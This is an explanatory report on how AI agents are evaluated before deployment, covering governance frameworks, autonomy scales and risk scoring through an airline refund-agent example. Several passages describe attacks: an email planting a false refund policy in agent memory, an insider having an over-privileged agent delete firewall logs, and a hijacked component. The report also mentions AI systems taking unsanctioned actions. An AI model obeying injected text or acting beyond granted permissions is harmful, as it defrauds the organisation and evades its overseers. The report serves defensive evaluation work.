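# What AI agents are tested for before deployment: autonomy, risk, control, reliability and robustness

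## What is evaluated before an agent is deployed, and who asks for it

An AI agent is software that uses a language model and tools to plan and carry out several steps towards a goal a person sets. Agents write and debug code, answer customers, manage calendars and shop for goods. Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing and review of an agent before it is allowed to act in real use. Evaluators look at how much the agent decides alone, how much harm its intended use could do, whether people can limit and stop it, whether it succeeds every time, and whether it still works when conditions change or someone attacks it.

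Governments, cybersecurity agencies and industry bodies published most of the agent-specific guidance on pre-deployment evaluation between late 2025 and mid-2026, and nearly all of it is voluntary.

Suppose an airline wants an agent to work through its customer-service inbox. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up their bookings, and can issue refunds of up to $200 on its own. A member of staff must approve larger refunds.

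### The parts of an agent

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists eight parts that agents usually share. The central part is a language model, which interprets the input and decides what to do next. Instructions in ordinary language give the model a role and limits. The airline's instructions would contain the refund policy. Memory stores information, such as a complaint that the same customer made in March, either briefly or across many sessions. A simple chatbot application already has these three parts.

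Agents also have planning, tools and protocols. Planning and reasoning is the model's trained ability to lay out the steps of a task, such as finding the booking, reading the fare rules, working out the amount, paying and replying. Tools carry out the steps. The model only produces text, but some of that text is a request to a tool, which then searches the booking database or moves the money. Protocols are shared formats for such requests. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent Protocol connects agents to one another.

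The list ends with controls and logs. Controls include access limits, guardrails (software that checks the agent's behaviour before, during or after an action) and requirements for human approval, such as the airline's rule on refunds above $200. Logs record what the agent did and decided, so that people can trace faults afterwards. IMDA added both to its list only in the May 2026 version, after feedback from more than 60 companies. An evaluator who follows the list therefore tests the safeguards as part of the agent, and treats the same software with its approval step switched off as a different agent.

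### Why testing the answers is not enough

A person who reads a chatbot's mistake may or may not act on it, but an agent's mistake may already be an action. The airline's agent could pay a $120 refund to the wrong customer, or pay the right one twice, and still send a courteous reply announcing the refund. An evaluator who graded only the replies would miss the error.

Many of the failures that IMDA describes happen before the agent gives a final answer. The model can make a plan that cannot achieve the task, or depart from a good plan halfway through. It can call a tool that does not exist, pick the wrong tool, or give the right tool the wrong input. Early mistakes can also lead to larger ones. In a supply chain, for example, one invented stock figure could result in orders that are far too large or far too small. IMDA therefore recommends testing the whole workflow, including the reasoning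 and the tool calls. The record of every step in one run is called a trajectory. IMDA suggests checking whether the agent completes the task accurately, follows the rules, asks for approval when it should, and calls the right tools in the right order with the right permissions and inputs. It also suggests checking how the agent responds to errors and unusual cases.

In a trial in Singapore, Google and three government bodies tested computer-use agents, which operate a browser and a computer, on several public-sector tasks. One task was to help citizens apply for social assistance. The testers gave the agent some irrelevant personal details and checked whether it left them out of the application. IMDA reports that the agent included them in a significant number of cases, but doesn't give a rate. The completed form was enough to reveal this failure, and the logged reasoning showed why it happened.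 Sometimes the agent had judged the details relevant, and sometimes it had assumed that it must enter everything it had received. A developer would write different instructions to correct each of these faults.

### Authority and autonomy

Two properties, authority and autonomy, determine most of what an agent can do in practice, and everyday language tends to merge them. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for organisations that adopt agents, defines authority as the permissions an organisation grants the agent to read, write, execute, communicate or transact across its systems and data. Authority can include the power to speak for the organisation and, if explicitly granted, to make binding commitments. The playbook defines autonomy as the degree to which the agent decides how to pursue an objective, sets its own sub-goals and acts without real-time human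 direction.

IMDA makes the same distinction but calls authority "action-space". An agent's action-space depends on its tools and their permissions, while its autonomy depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. The two can vary separately, as IMDA illustrates with a software-engineering agent. If the agent can access every file but change none, and can diagnose a fault as it sees fit, it has considerable autonomy but little authority. If it can browse the web and modify files, but only with human approval at each step, it has considerable authority but little autonomy. If it can independently browse, write code, run tests and release the result, it has a good deal of both.

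*How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance* (Larsen, 2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which has medium autonomy and low authority because it chooses its own route across the floor but can do very little else. Larsen, who leads work on AI safety at the World Economic Forum, treats both properties as design choices rather than facts about the technology. An organisation that dislikes an evaluation result can therefore often change the agent's permissions or instructions without changing the model.

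An agent with too much authority can do damage even when it decides almost nothing for itself. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cybersecurity agencies, describes a scenario in which a company gives an agent broad write access to its computers so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch everywhere and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, and its permissions let it delete the logs even though the request came from outside the privileged IT group.

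The airline's $200 limit involves both authority and autonomy. Permission to use the refund tool is authority. Requiring a person to approve larger refunds reduces autonomy, because the agent no longer makes that decision. Engineers can put this rule in the agent's instructions or in the payment system. If it is only in the instructions, the agent can still technically pay out $900. If the payment system rejects any refund above $200 that lacks a staff member's approval, the rule also limits the agent's authority, and it holds even when the model misreads its instructions. An evaluator can tell the two designs apart by sending the refund tool a $900 request without an approval.

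IMDA gives "capabilities" as another name for action-space, whereas many researchers use "capability" to mean what a model could do if it had the freedom. For example, a model that can write working attack code has that capability even if nobody connects it to a network. The World Economic Forum's playbook starts from this difference between ability and permission. Its working group found that organisations understand what an agent can do but struggle to define what it should be allowed to do in a given workflow.

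### Testing the deployment and testing the model

Deployment-level evaluation examines one agent with its tools, permissions and setting, while model-level evaluation examines the underlying language model, whatever people later use it for. Terminology varies between publications. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for the UK public sector, uses "testing" for the whole system and "evaluation" for the model inside it, so people working in the UK and Singapore could use the same word for different work.

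Good results for a model do not automatically carry over to an agent that uses it. Larsen accepts that benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests models on fixing real software problems, give early signals, but argues that assurance comes from tests in conditions that mirror the deployment. Some faults also lie outside the language model, where no benchmark of it would expose them. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation lets an agent sort customer-support tickets and look up account information. It adds a scheduling component from another supplier without thoroughly reviewing the component's privileges, and the system checks permissions only at start-up, not at each request. An attacker who takes over the component can use sensitive account functions and, from there, reach neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The airline's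 agent, which also sits between customer messages and payments, could have the same weakness.

For this reason the World Economic Forum ties authorisation to the deployment. It treats several agents working together as one system, with combined tools and end-to-end authority. The Forum also warns in its playbook that many agents in a company may share one model, so a single flaw can spread through all of them at once. It takes this as a reason to authorise and monitor every deployment separately. This is at least as good a reason to examine the model, since ten teams that each test their own agent could all miss the same flaw.

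Model developers do most of the model-level evaluation, often under their own safety frameworks, which some laws now require. Government institutes and outside auditors also examine some models. At the deployment level, the organisation that wants to use the agent is mainly responsible for evaluation. Larsen expects it to work closely with the developer, because the developer knows the system while the adopter has the data and understands the setting. For example, the airline's supplier may know exactly how the model calls the refund tool, but only the airline can say what a correct refund is under its fare rules.

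The World Economic Forum further divides the work within the deploying organisation. The deployment's owner defines the agent's job and remains accountable for the outcome. Engineers set the technical limits, subject specialists decide what performance is acceptable, and the risk, compliance and legal departments approve delegating the work to the agent. A deployer that buys its AI may have no access to the model or the code. For US federal agencies in that position, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) prescribes alternatives. The agency can query the service and observe the outputs, or it can give the vendor test data and obtain the results, in which case the vendor tests its own product.

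Organisations that evaluate their own agents usually want those agents to go live, and the frameworks deal with this conflict of interest in different ways. OMB requires a reviewer from the same agency who took no part in development. The UK framework allows for external assessors and mentions outside audits as an option before high-risk systems are released. City Developments Limited, a Singaporean property company, brought in an outside firm, Knovel Engineering, to test whether its internal agent leaked data between departments. According to IMDA, Knovel used seven user accounts and four business domains. Its testers logged in with restricted accounts and moved gradually towards forbidden subjects over several turns. For example, a user with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. The testers then compared the answers with those that authorised users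 received. This was a deployment-level test in the strict sense, because any such leak would depend on the company's own accounts and access rules.

### The frameworks and their legal force

IMDA's framework is for any organisation that wants to deploy agents, whether it builds or buys them. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency writes only for government agencies. Its guidance on agents adds eight statements and 25 criteria, four of which concern evaluation, to an existing technical standard for AI. The guidance from the six cybersecurity agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. The UK framework covers every kind of AI from fixed rules to agents. Departments may adapt it, and it is presented as "not a checklist or a rigid standard".

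The World Economic Forum and the consultancy Capgemini wrote both *AI Agents in Action* (2025) and the playbook of the following year, which has the same main title. The 2025 paper introduced a way to classify agents and match oversight to them, and the playbook adds a written authorisation record for each deployment.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far set up a programme but not a list of checks. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (17 February 2026) names three aims: industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The resulting guidelines will be voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

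Industry has its own standards. Companies can seek certification against AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that works on insurance for agents. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a list of the ten most serious security risks in agentic applications.

Only the EU AI Act and OMB's memorandum M-25-21 bind anyone, and neither is specific to agents.

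| Framework | Issuer | Date | Addressee | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, v1.5 | IMDA, Singapore | 20 May 2026, updated 5 June | Organisations deploying agents | No |
| Agentic addendum to the AI technical standard | Digital Transformation Agency, Australia | Undated | Australian government agencies | No, best-practice guidance |
| Careful adoption of agentic AI services | Australian Signals Directorate and five partners | May 2026 | Government, critical infrastructure, industry | No |
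| AI Agents in Action: Foundations for Evaluation and Governance | World Economic Forum | 27 November 2025 | Organisations adopting agents | No |
| AI Agents in Action: A Playbook | World Economic Forum | 26 May 2026 | Teams piloting, evaluating and deploying agents | No |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | NIST, United States | 17 February 2026 | Industry and standards bodies | No |
| Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI | UK cross-government testing community | Living document | UK public bodies | No, an adaptable baseline |
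| AI Act | European Union | In force since August 2024; high-risk rules apply from December 2027 | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Yes |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | OMB, United States | 3 April 2025 | Federal agencies | Yes |
| AIUC-1 | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | 2025 | Companies selling or using agents | No, optional certificate |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP | December 2025 | Developers and security teams | No |

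The AI Act's most demanding requirements, which concern "high-risk" systems, were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them because technical standards and official guidance were late. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline.

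The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, including employment, education, law enforcement, migration, access to essential services and the courts. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one. The core obligations have not changed. The European Commission has until August 2027 to publish final guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, so a company with a borderline agent may have only a few months between the guidelines and the December deadline.

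In the United States, OMB's strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A use can qualify even if a person oversees the decision. Before deployment, the agency must test the system and complete an impact assessment. An independent reviewer examines the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. If a use does not meet the minimum practices, the agency must safely discontinue it. Limited pilots are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement in writing if it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.

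Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop contacted 28 of them for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and found uneven results. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and had retired four others or moved them back to the pre-deployment stage. NASA's one high-impact use still lacked its independent review. The Department of Energy had relabelled two uses, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. Some agencies, including the departments of Justice and Homeland Security, had not posted an updated inventory. Because agencies classify their own uses, they can exempt much of what they deploy from a binding rule without breaking it.

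In August 2026, the federal personnel office (OPM) said that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening, but the presumption holds only where the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. The duty to test therefore depends on how much weight a recruiter gives to the software's ranking, which is hard to establish from a description of the software.

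No framework in the table would require the airline to test its agent before launch. OMB's memorandum applies only to federal agencies, and an agent that handles ordinary ticket refunds falls in none of the AI Act's high-risk areas, although the Act's separate transparency duties have applied since August 2026. The airline's managers would have to decide how much evidence they want before the agent starts paying refunds.

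## Rating how much an agent decides for itself

The airline's managers could begin by rating the agent's autonomy on a scale that usually runs from software that acts only on command to software that finishes a task with nobody involved. Such scales are older than language models. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea work. The car industry has a similar scale for driving automation.

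### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a scale that several later frameworks have borrowed. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and it names each level after the role left to the user.

| User's role | Who plans the work | When the agent turns to the user | What the user can do meanwhile |
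|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user | Before it does anything the user has not asked for | Run the whole workflow |
| 2. Collaborator | Both | Often, as part of shared work | Edit the plan and the output, take over any task |
| 3. Consultant | The agent, with the user's feedback | When it wants preferences, expertise or missing information | Pause the agent, comment, request changes |
| 4. Approver | The agent | Only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off | Approve, reject, supply passwords |
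| 5. Observer | The agent | Never | Read the logs, switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from ability by keeping the model, tools and computer the same at every level and changing only how the user and agent interact. In their example, a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. A user acting as an operator does the searching and reading, while the agent suggests queries and summarises reports on request. A collaborator might keep the data analysis and hand the reading to the agent. The consultant and approver roles differ less. Before writing the final report, the agent might ask a consultant what it should look like, whereas it would choose a bulleted document itself and ask an approver for a yes or no. If the user is an observer, the agent writes the report without asking.

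The names can mislead because other researchers use them for the AI instead of the user. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, also includes the scale of Morris and colleagues (2023), in which "AI as a consultant" is level 2 and "AI as a collaborator" is level 3. "Consultant" therefore implies less autonomy than "collaborator" on that scale, but more on the scale that describes the user's role. An evaluator who writes "consultant level" in a report needs to name the scale.

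### Shorter scales from Singapore and the UK

IMDA cites Feng and colleagues but uses four levels of human involvement. At the first level, "agent proposes, human operates", a person reviews and approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time. At the third, the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount. At the fourth, it needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

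The two scales differ in more than their number of levels. Feng and colleagues distinguish a collaborator, who can take over the agent's work, from a consultant, who cannot, but Singapore's second level covers both people who can take over and people who can only pause the agent. An agent that plans an entire job by itself but asks permission for every click is at the bottom of Singapore's scale. Feng and colleagues would hardly put its user at their lowest level, operator, because an operator does the planning.

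IMDA's account of autonomy has two factors, human involvement and the agent's instructions, but the four levels leave out the instructions. An agent that follows a detailed script unattended overnight would have high autonomy if judged by human involvement, but low autonomy if judged by its instructions.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses only three categories, which Turner sets out in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. With a human in the loop, people approve actions before they happen. With a human on the loop, people monitor the agent and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the agent operates without human review. The NCSC published its interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took actions nobody had sanctioned (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). It wants organisations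 to decide how much autonomy a job needs before choosing controls, and to reassess that decision regularly.

The user whom Feng and colleagues call an observer could be on the loop or out of it under the NCSC's categories. A human is on the loop if an employee follows the log and is ready to use the off switch, but out of the loop if nobody opens the log. The same software can therefore change category depending on how its monitoring is staffed.

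### Rating the airline's agent

To rate the airline's agent on any of these scales, an evaluator needs the agent's instructions, the list of actions that require approval, and a description of what staff can do while it works. On Singapore's scale, the agent is at the third of four levels because it needs approval for refunds over $200. IMDA's example for that level is a payment above a set amount.

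Under the NCSC's categories, the same approval step puts a human in the loop, the category with the most human control. The two ratings conflict because Singapore's levels depend on how often a person must approve something, while the NCSC's categories describe what happens before a given action. If nineteen refunds in twenty are below $200, a human is in the loop for one refund in twenty. For the other nineteen, a human is on the loop if staff watch the payments and can stop them, and out of the loop otherwise.

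On Feng and colleagues' scale, the agent seems to be at level 4, where the user is an approver. However, they define the user as whoever makes the initial request, and at the airline that is arguably the customer who sent the email. The customer can't approve, pause or correct anything. The scale fits best when the same person gives the task and supervises it, as with a personal assistant or a coding tool.

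A rating of an agent's autonomy should state whose involvement it counts, because that choice can change the rating. One of IMDA's case studies is an IT helpdesk agent from Dayos, an automation company. When an employee needs a password reset, the agent proposes a fix and the employee confirms it or objects until the problem is solved. Dayos describes these tickets as fully automated because no engineer takes part, even though the employee confirms every fix.

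### Scoring the code without running it

The airline's description of its agent might be wrong or out of date. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of autonomy in the orchestration code, the software that passes messages between the model, its tools and people. They scored applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, as lower, middle or higher autonomy on five attributes: the actions an agent can take, the environment it runs in, how freely its component agents interact, how it involves humans, and how well people can observe it.

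Much of the scoring depends on a few settings. For example, an AutoGen application scores lower for autonomy if its "human_input_mode" is "always", in the middle if it is "terminate" (the agents consult a person only about when to stop), and higher if it is "never". Another setting determines whether the agent's code runs inside a container, a closed-off software environment that protects the host computer.

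Three researchers scored ten applications, five chosen for their popularity and five for their significance. Seven had the highest score for human involvement, which means their agents never consulted the user. Eight had the highest score for actions, usually because they could run arbitrary code. None had the highest score for observability, because all of them at least kept logs.

The researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Overall kappa was 0.64, which they describe as substantial. By attribute, it was 0.67 for the interaction between agents, 0.65 for human involvement, 0.60 for the environment, 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions. Developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks, which makes the possible actions hard to determine from the code. Actions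 and environment are matters of authority, so the method did better on the attributes closest to autonomy, although ten applications are a small sample.

Even when raters agree, they can give similarly structured applications very different scores. Dream Team and GraphRAG each have one component agent that involves a human and others that don't, yet the raters gave Dream Team the highest autonomy score for human involvement and GraphRAG the lowest. Under the "always" setting, the agent asks for input after every step, but it may carry on after a delay if the developer has also set an automatic reply. An evaluator who found "always" in the airline's configuration would still have to check whether a refund goes through when nobody answers.

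Code inspection costs little and cannot cause an accident, so a company can use it early in development and repeat it for every version. Most of the applications kept AutoGen's default oversight settings, so it makes sense to check first for departures from them. One application, Composio, consistently overrode the default and ran code outside the container. However, inspection requires access to the code, which a buyer may not have, and it cannot show how an agent behaves with a real user.

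### Watching the agent in test runs

Feng and colleagues propose testing this with assisted evaluation. The evaluator chooses a set of tasks and a success threshold, then runs the agent without help. If the agent reaches the threshold, it is at level 5. If it fails, a standby user joins the next round but only approves or rejects its actions, as at level 4. In later rounds the user also gives advice, then shares the work, with involvement increasing until the agent reaches the threshold. The evaluator assigns the level from a log of what the user had to do. An agent at level 1 would need five rounds, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects and moving up or down from there.

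They have not published results. They argue that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability, but their test finds the least help an agent needs to succeed, which depends heavily on capability. Suppose one airline agent fails the first round because the payment system requires approval for a $900 refund, and another fails because it misreads the fare rules. Both drop below level 5, but only the first has limited autonomy by design. Harder emails or a stricter threshold would also lower the rating without changing how much the agent is allowed to decide.

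The runs are still useful for checking a rating based on documents. Their logs show whether the agent asks before every action on the list, and whether it asks about things it should handle alone.

### What usage data add

Once people use an agent, its provider can measure how much freedom they give it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and traffic from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models. The company could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but could see only individual tool calls in the customers' traffic.

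The median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Anthropic accepts that turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model shortens turns and a more ambitious task lengthens them. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that it was not due to capability alone.

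The figures on approval are more useful for rating. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can turn on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned it on in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions in more than 40%. Claude Code is at the lowest level of Singapore's scale with its default settings and at the highest with full automatic approval. A rating based on the defaults would be wrong for a large share of sessions, especially among experienced users.

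Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring and stepping in. That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and many interruptions had little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

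An agent's autonomy also depends on how often it stops to ask for clarification. Claude Code did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A new model that asks less often would make the agent more autonomous in practice, even if its permissions and approval rules stayed the same.

For the customers' agents, Claude rated 998,481 tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk, and Anthropic averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Automated checks on the health of computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, whereas retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.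 Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. However, Anthropic cannot see reviews that customers carry out in their own systems.

Anthropic concludes that governments should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and it did not compare how much damage occurred under the two styles of supervision. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where people can test the output before they release it. The airline can't test a refund before issuing it, and it will have no usage data until it runs a pilot.

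### One level for the agent or a rating for each action

The Dayos helpdesk agent's level of autonomy depends on the ticket. It resolves about 60% of tickets with only the employee's confirmation. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair, but an engineer must approve the repair before anything happens. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A rating based on the agent's freest behaviour would be wrong for 40% of tickets, and an average rating would not accurately describe any of the three groups.

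An agent's level also depends on which actions people must approve, and those approvals may mean little. Feng and colleagues warn of "meaningless rubber stamping" by users who have stopped paying attention. If the airline's staff approve every large refund without reading the requests, the agent decides all refunds in practice, but its official level stays the same. Feng and colleagues also argue that an agent that needs only one easy approval to earn money is about as risky as one that needs none.

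Organisations use levels anyway, because they have to sort many agents quickly. The pharmaceutical company MSD assigns its agents to five levels of agency that take account of permissions, data and human oversight. According to IMDA, agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle get an impact assessment, and those at the top go to the company's architecture reviewers and, where appropriate, to testing. Feng and colleagues propose that outside bodies certify the maximum level at which an agent may operate. A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate.

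Levels also help regulators to reason about agents they have not seen, since no regulator could separately analyse every action of every firm's agents. The Mills Review, written for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, uses Feng and colleagues' scale to find where financial rules stop working well. According to Berchem's summary in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, it becomes unclear by level 3 what counts as financial advice. At level 4, managers struggle to oversee AI-run processes as the rules on their personal accountability require, and firms struggle to show that customers understood and consented.

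Firms told the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, that duties should depend on what a system does and how much autonomy it has in its context, not on whether it is labelled "agentic". Cihon and colleagues leave open whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. Rating each action settles this, because the comparison then depends on which actions each agent takes before approval.

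Rating each action separately can miss their combined effect. The airline's agent might settle a $450 claim with three refunds of $150, each within its limit. Anthropic had the same problem with its customers' tool calls, which it could not link into longer sequences. An evaluator therefore also has to rate the agent's freedom to combine actions, and test runs reveal such combinations better than a list of permissions does.

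Ratings by type of action are more informative than a single level for deciding whether to release an agent, but a single level is adequate for deciding how thoroughly to review it. That level should be based on the most consequential thing the agent can do without approval. At the airline, this is issuing a refund of up to $200, or a series of them, even though the managers would probably first mention the approval step for larger refunds.

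## Rating the risk of the intended use and setting conditions for release

The airline's managers know that the agent can pay a $200 refund, or a series of them, without approval. To decide whether to allow this, they need a risk profile, which rates an intended use by how likely harm is and how severe it would be.

IMDA points out that ordinary software with fixed steps serves some uses better than an agent. The World Economic Forum suggests using an agent when people can describe the goal and the limits but not every step. The airline's customers explain their problems in many different ways, so a language model is useful for reading their emails. But once the system has the fare type and the cancellation date, a fixed formula can often work out the refund. If the airline uses the formula instead of the model for that calculation, it has one less source of error to rate.

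### Singapore's risk factors

IMDA lists five factors that affect the severity of harm. The first is the domain, including how much error it tolerates and how many important processes depend on the agent. A mistake in a payment matters more than one in a summary of an internal meeting. The second is access to sensitive data, which is riskier if the agent remembers the data across sessions. The third is access to external systems, because the agent could leak data to them or overload them with requests. The fourth is the scope of its actions, which depends on whether it can change data or only read it and how many different things its tools let it do. The fifth is whether its actions can be reversed. A meeting is easy to reschedule, but a contract may create obligations that remain even after a mistake is corrected.

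Five more factors affect likelihood. An agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable than one that follows a set procedure, and a task with many steps or difficult judgements leaves more room for error. Contact with external systems also matters here because it exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material the agent reads are meant to make it act against its user's wishes. Using an outside provider may limit what the organisation can see and control. A system of several agents can behave in ways that nobody expected from the individual agents.

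As *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) notes, Singapore does not sort risks into classes as the EU AI Act does, from unacceptable to minimal. IMDA describes types of harm instead, such as unauthorised actions and data breaches. It also gives no scale for the factors and no formula for combining them, so the airline would have to choose its own. With a simple scale of low, medium and high, its ratings might look like this:

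| Factor | The airline's agent | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| **Impact** | | |
| Domain and use | Pays out money, but at most $200 at a time without approval | Medium |
| Sensitive data | Reads bookings and personal emails, and remembers past complaints | High |
| External systems | Sends emails to customers and refunds to their banks | Medium |
| Scope of actions | Has a few fixed tools, two of which act on the outside world | Medium |
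| Reversibility | Cannot recall an email, and the airline may struggle to recover a payment | High |
| **Likelihood** | | |
| Autonomy | Follows a refund policy but decides most cases alone | Medium |
| Task complexity | Must apply fare rules to untidy accounts of what happened | Medium |
| Exposure | Reads messages from anyone who has the address | High |
| Outside provider | Comes from a supplier that knows its workings better than the airline does | Medium |
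| System complexity | Works alone, in a simple sequence | Low |

An average of these ratings would be close to medium, which would be misleading because the main danger comes from several factors together. Strangers can write to an agent that can send money, and the money is hard to get back. The individual ratings are more useful for finding changes to the design. For example, the payment system could return money only to the card that paid for the ticket. This would stop a fraudster from collecting another passenger's refund, although a customer could still get a refund that the fare rules don't allow.

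### Following untrusted data through the system

Threat modelling makes this kind of analysis more specific by having evaluators write out the steps an attacker might take to compromise the system and rate each scenario. For complicated agents, IMDA recommends a related method called taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data can move through every workflow.

At the airline, every customer email is untrusted. Its text goes to the model, where it can influence which tool the agent calls and what amount it requests. The text may also enter the agent's memory and affect another conversation weeks later. A fraudster could send an email claiming that the airline now refunds all cancelled tickets in full. If the agent stored this as a fact, a second email could request a refund under the invented policy. Tracing the text's path shows two places for a check, before anything enters memory and before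 the payment system accepts an amount.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise teams to start from current lists of known threats, including those from OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They also recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that looks for hazards in the interactions between software, people and equipment, which can arise even when each component works as designed.

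### Starting from what the agent can do

Threat modelling requires expertise that many development teams lack. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) therefore proposes the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework, which gives developers a ready-made list of risks. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. The framework is different from the TrustX method for classifying agents, which is also abbreviated ARC.

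Developers begin by choosing from 13 capabilities, such as running code, searching the internet and carrying out business transactions. A capability here is an action the system can take on its own with its tools, so the term is closer to authority than to the model's ability. Khoo and colleagues prefer capabilities to a list of tools because many products do the same job, while a single connection to the code-hosting service GitHub allows many different actions. They also expect people without technical training to understand risks more easily when the risks are tied to actions.

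For each capability, developers record risks in a register, noting the source of each risk, the way the system fails and the resulting hazard. The failure may come from the agent, from someone who manipulates it, or from a faulty tool or resource. The register also includes risks from the agent's components and design, which apply whatever the agent does. Developers score every applicable risk from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood, and set aside those below their organisation's threshold. They then apply controls to the others and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

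The airline's developers would choose "business transactions" and "official communication", among others. For business transactions, the draft register includes unauthorised payments and leaked payment credentials. One suggested control is to let the agent propose transactions but have a separate program execute them. For official communication, the register includes inaccurate promises. For example, the agent might promise a stranded passenger a hotel room that the airline doesn't offer. An evaluator who thought only about refunds could miss this risk.

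Khoo and colleagues apply the method to two imaginary agents. A research assistant has 38 applicable risks, of which ten pass the threshold and lead to 17 controls. A coding agent for people who cannot program has 48 applicable risks, of which 25 pass. The difference is partly due to the coding agent's company having a lower threshold for likelihood, so the totals cannot be compared directly. The examples show that developers can use the method to narrow down a long list of risks. Khoo and colleagues leave to future work whether the chosen controls prevent harm.

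GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* ties each impact score to an amount of financial loss, and organisations can adjust these amounts. A loss below $10,000 scores 2, up to $100,000 scores 3, up to $1 million scores 4, and anything larger scores 5. One mistaken $200 refund would score 2. However, if fraudsters found a message that always worked and used it 600 times, the airline would lose $120,000, which scores 4. The evaluator must therefore rate the whole attack as well as the single refund. A limit of $5,000 on the agent's total daily refunds would bring the score back to 2 if staff noticed the attack within a day.

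### What multiplying the scores hides

Many organisations score a risk by multiplying its impact by its likelihood. GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* does this for a six-agent fact-checking system. It keeps only risks that score above 9 (3 × 3), which leaves six of 35. All six score at least 4 on both scales, so almost any rule would have kept them.

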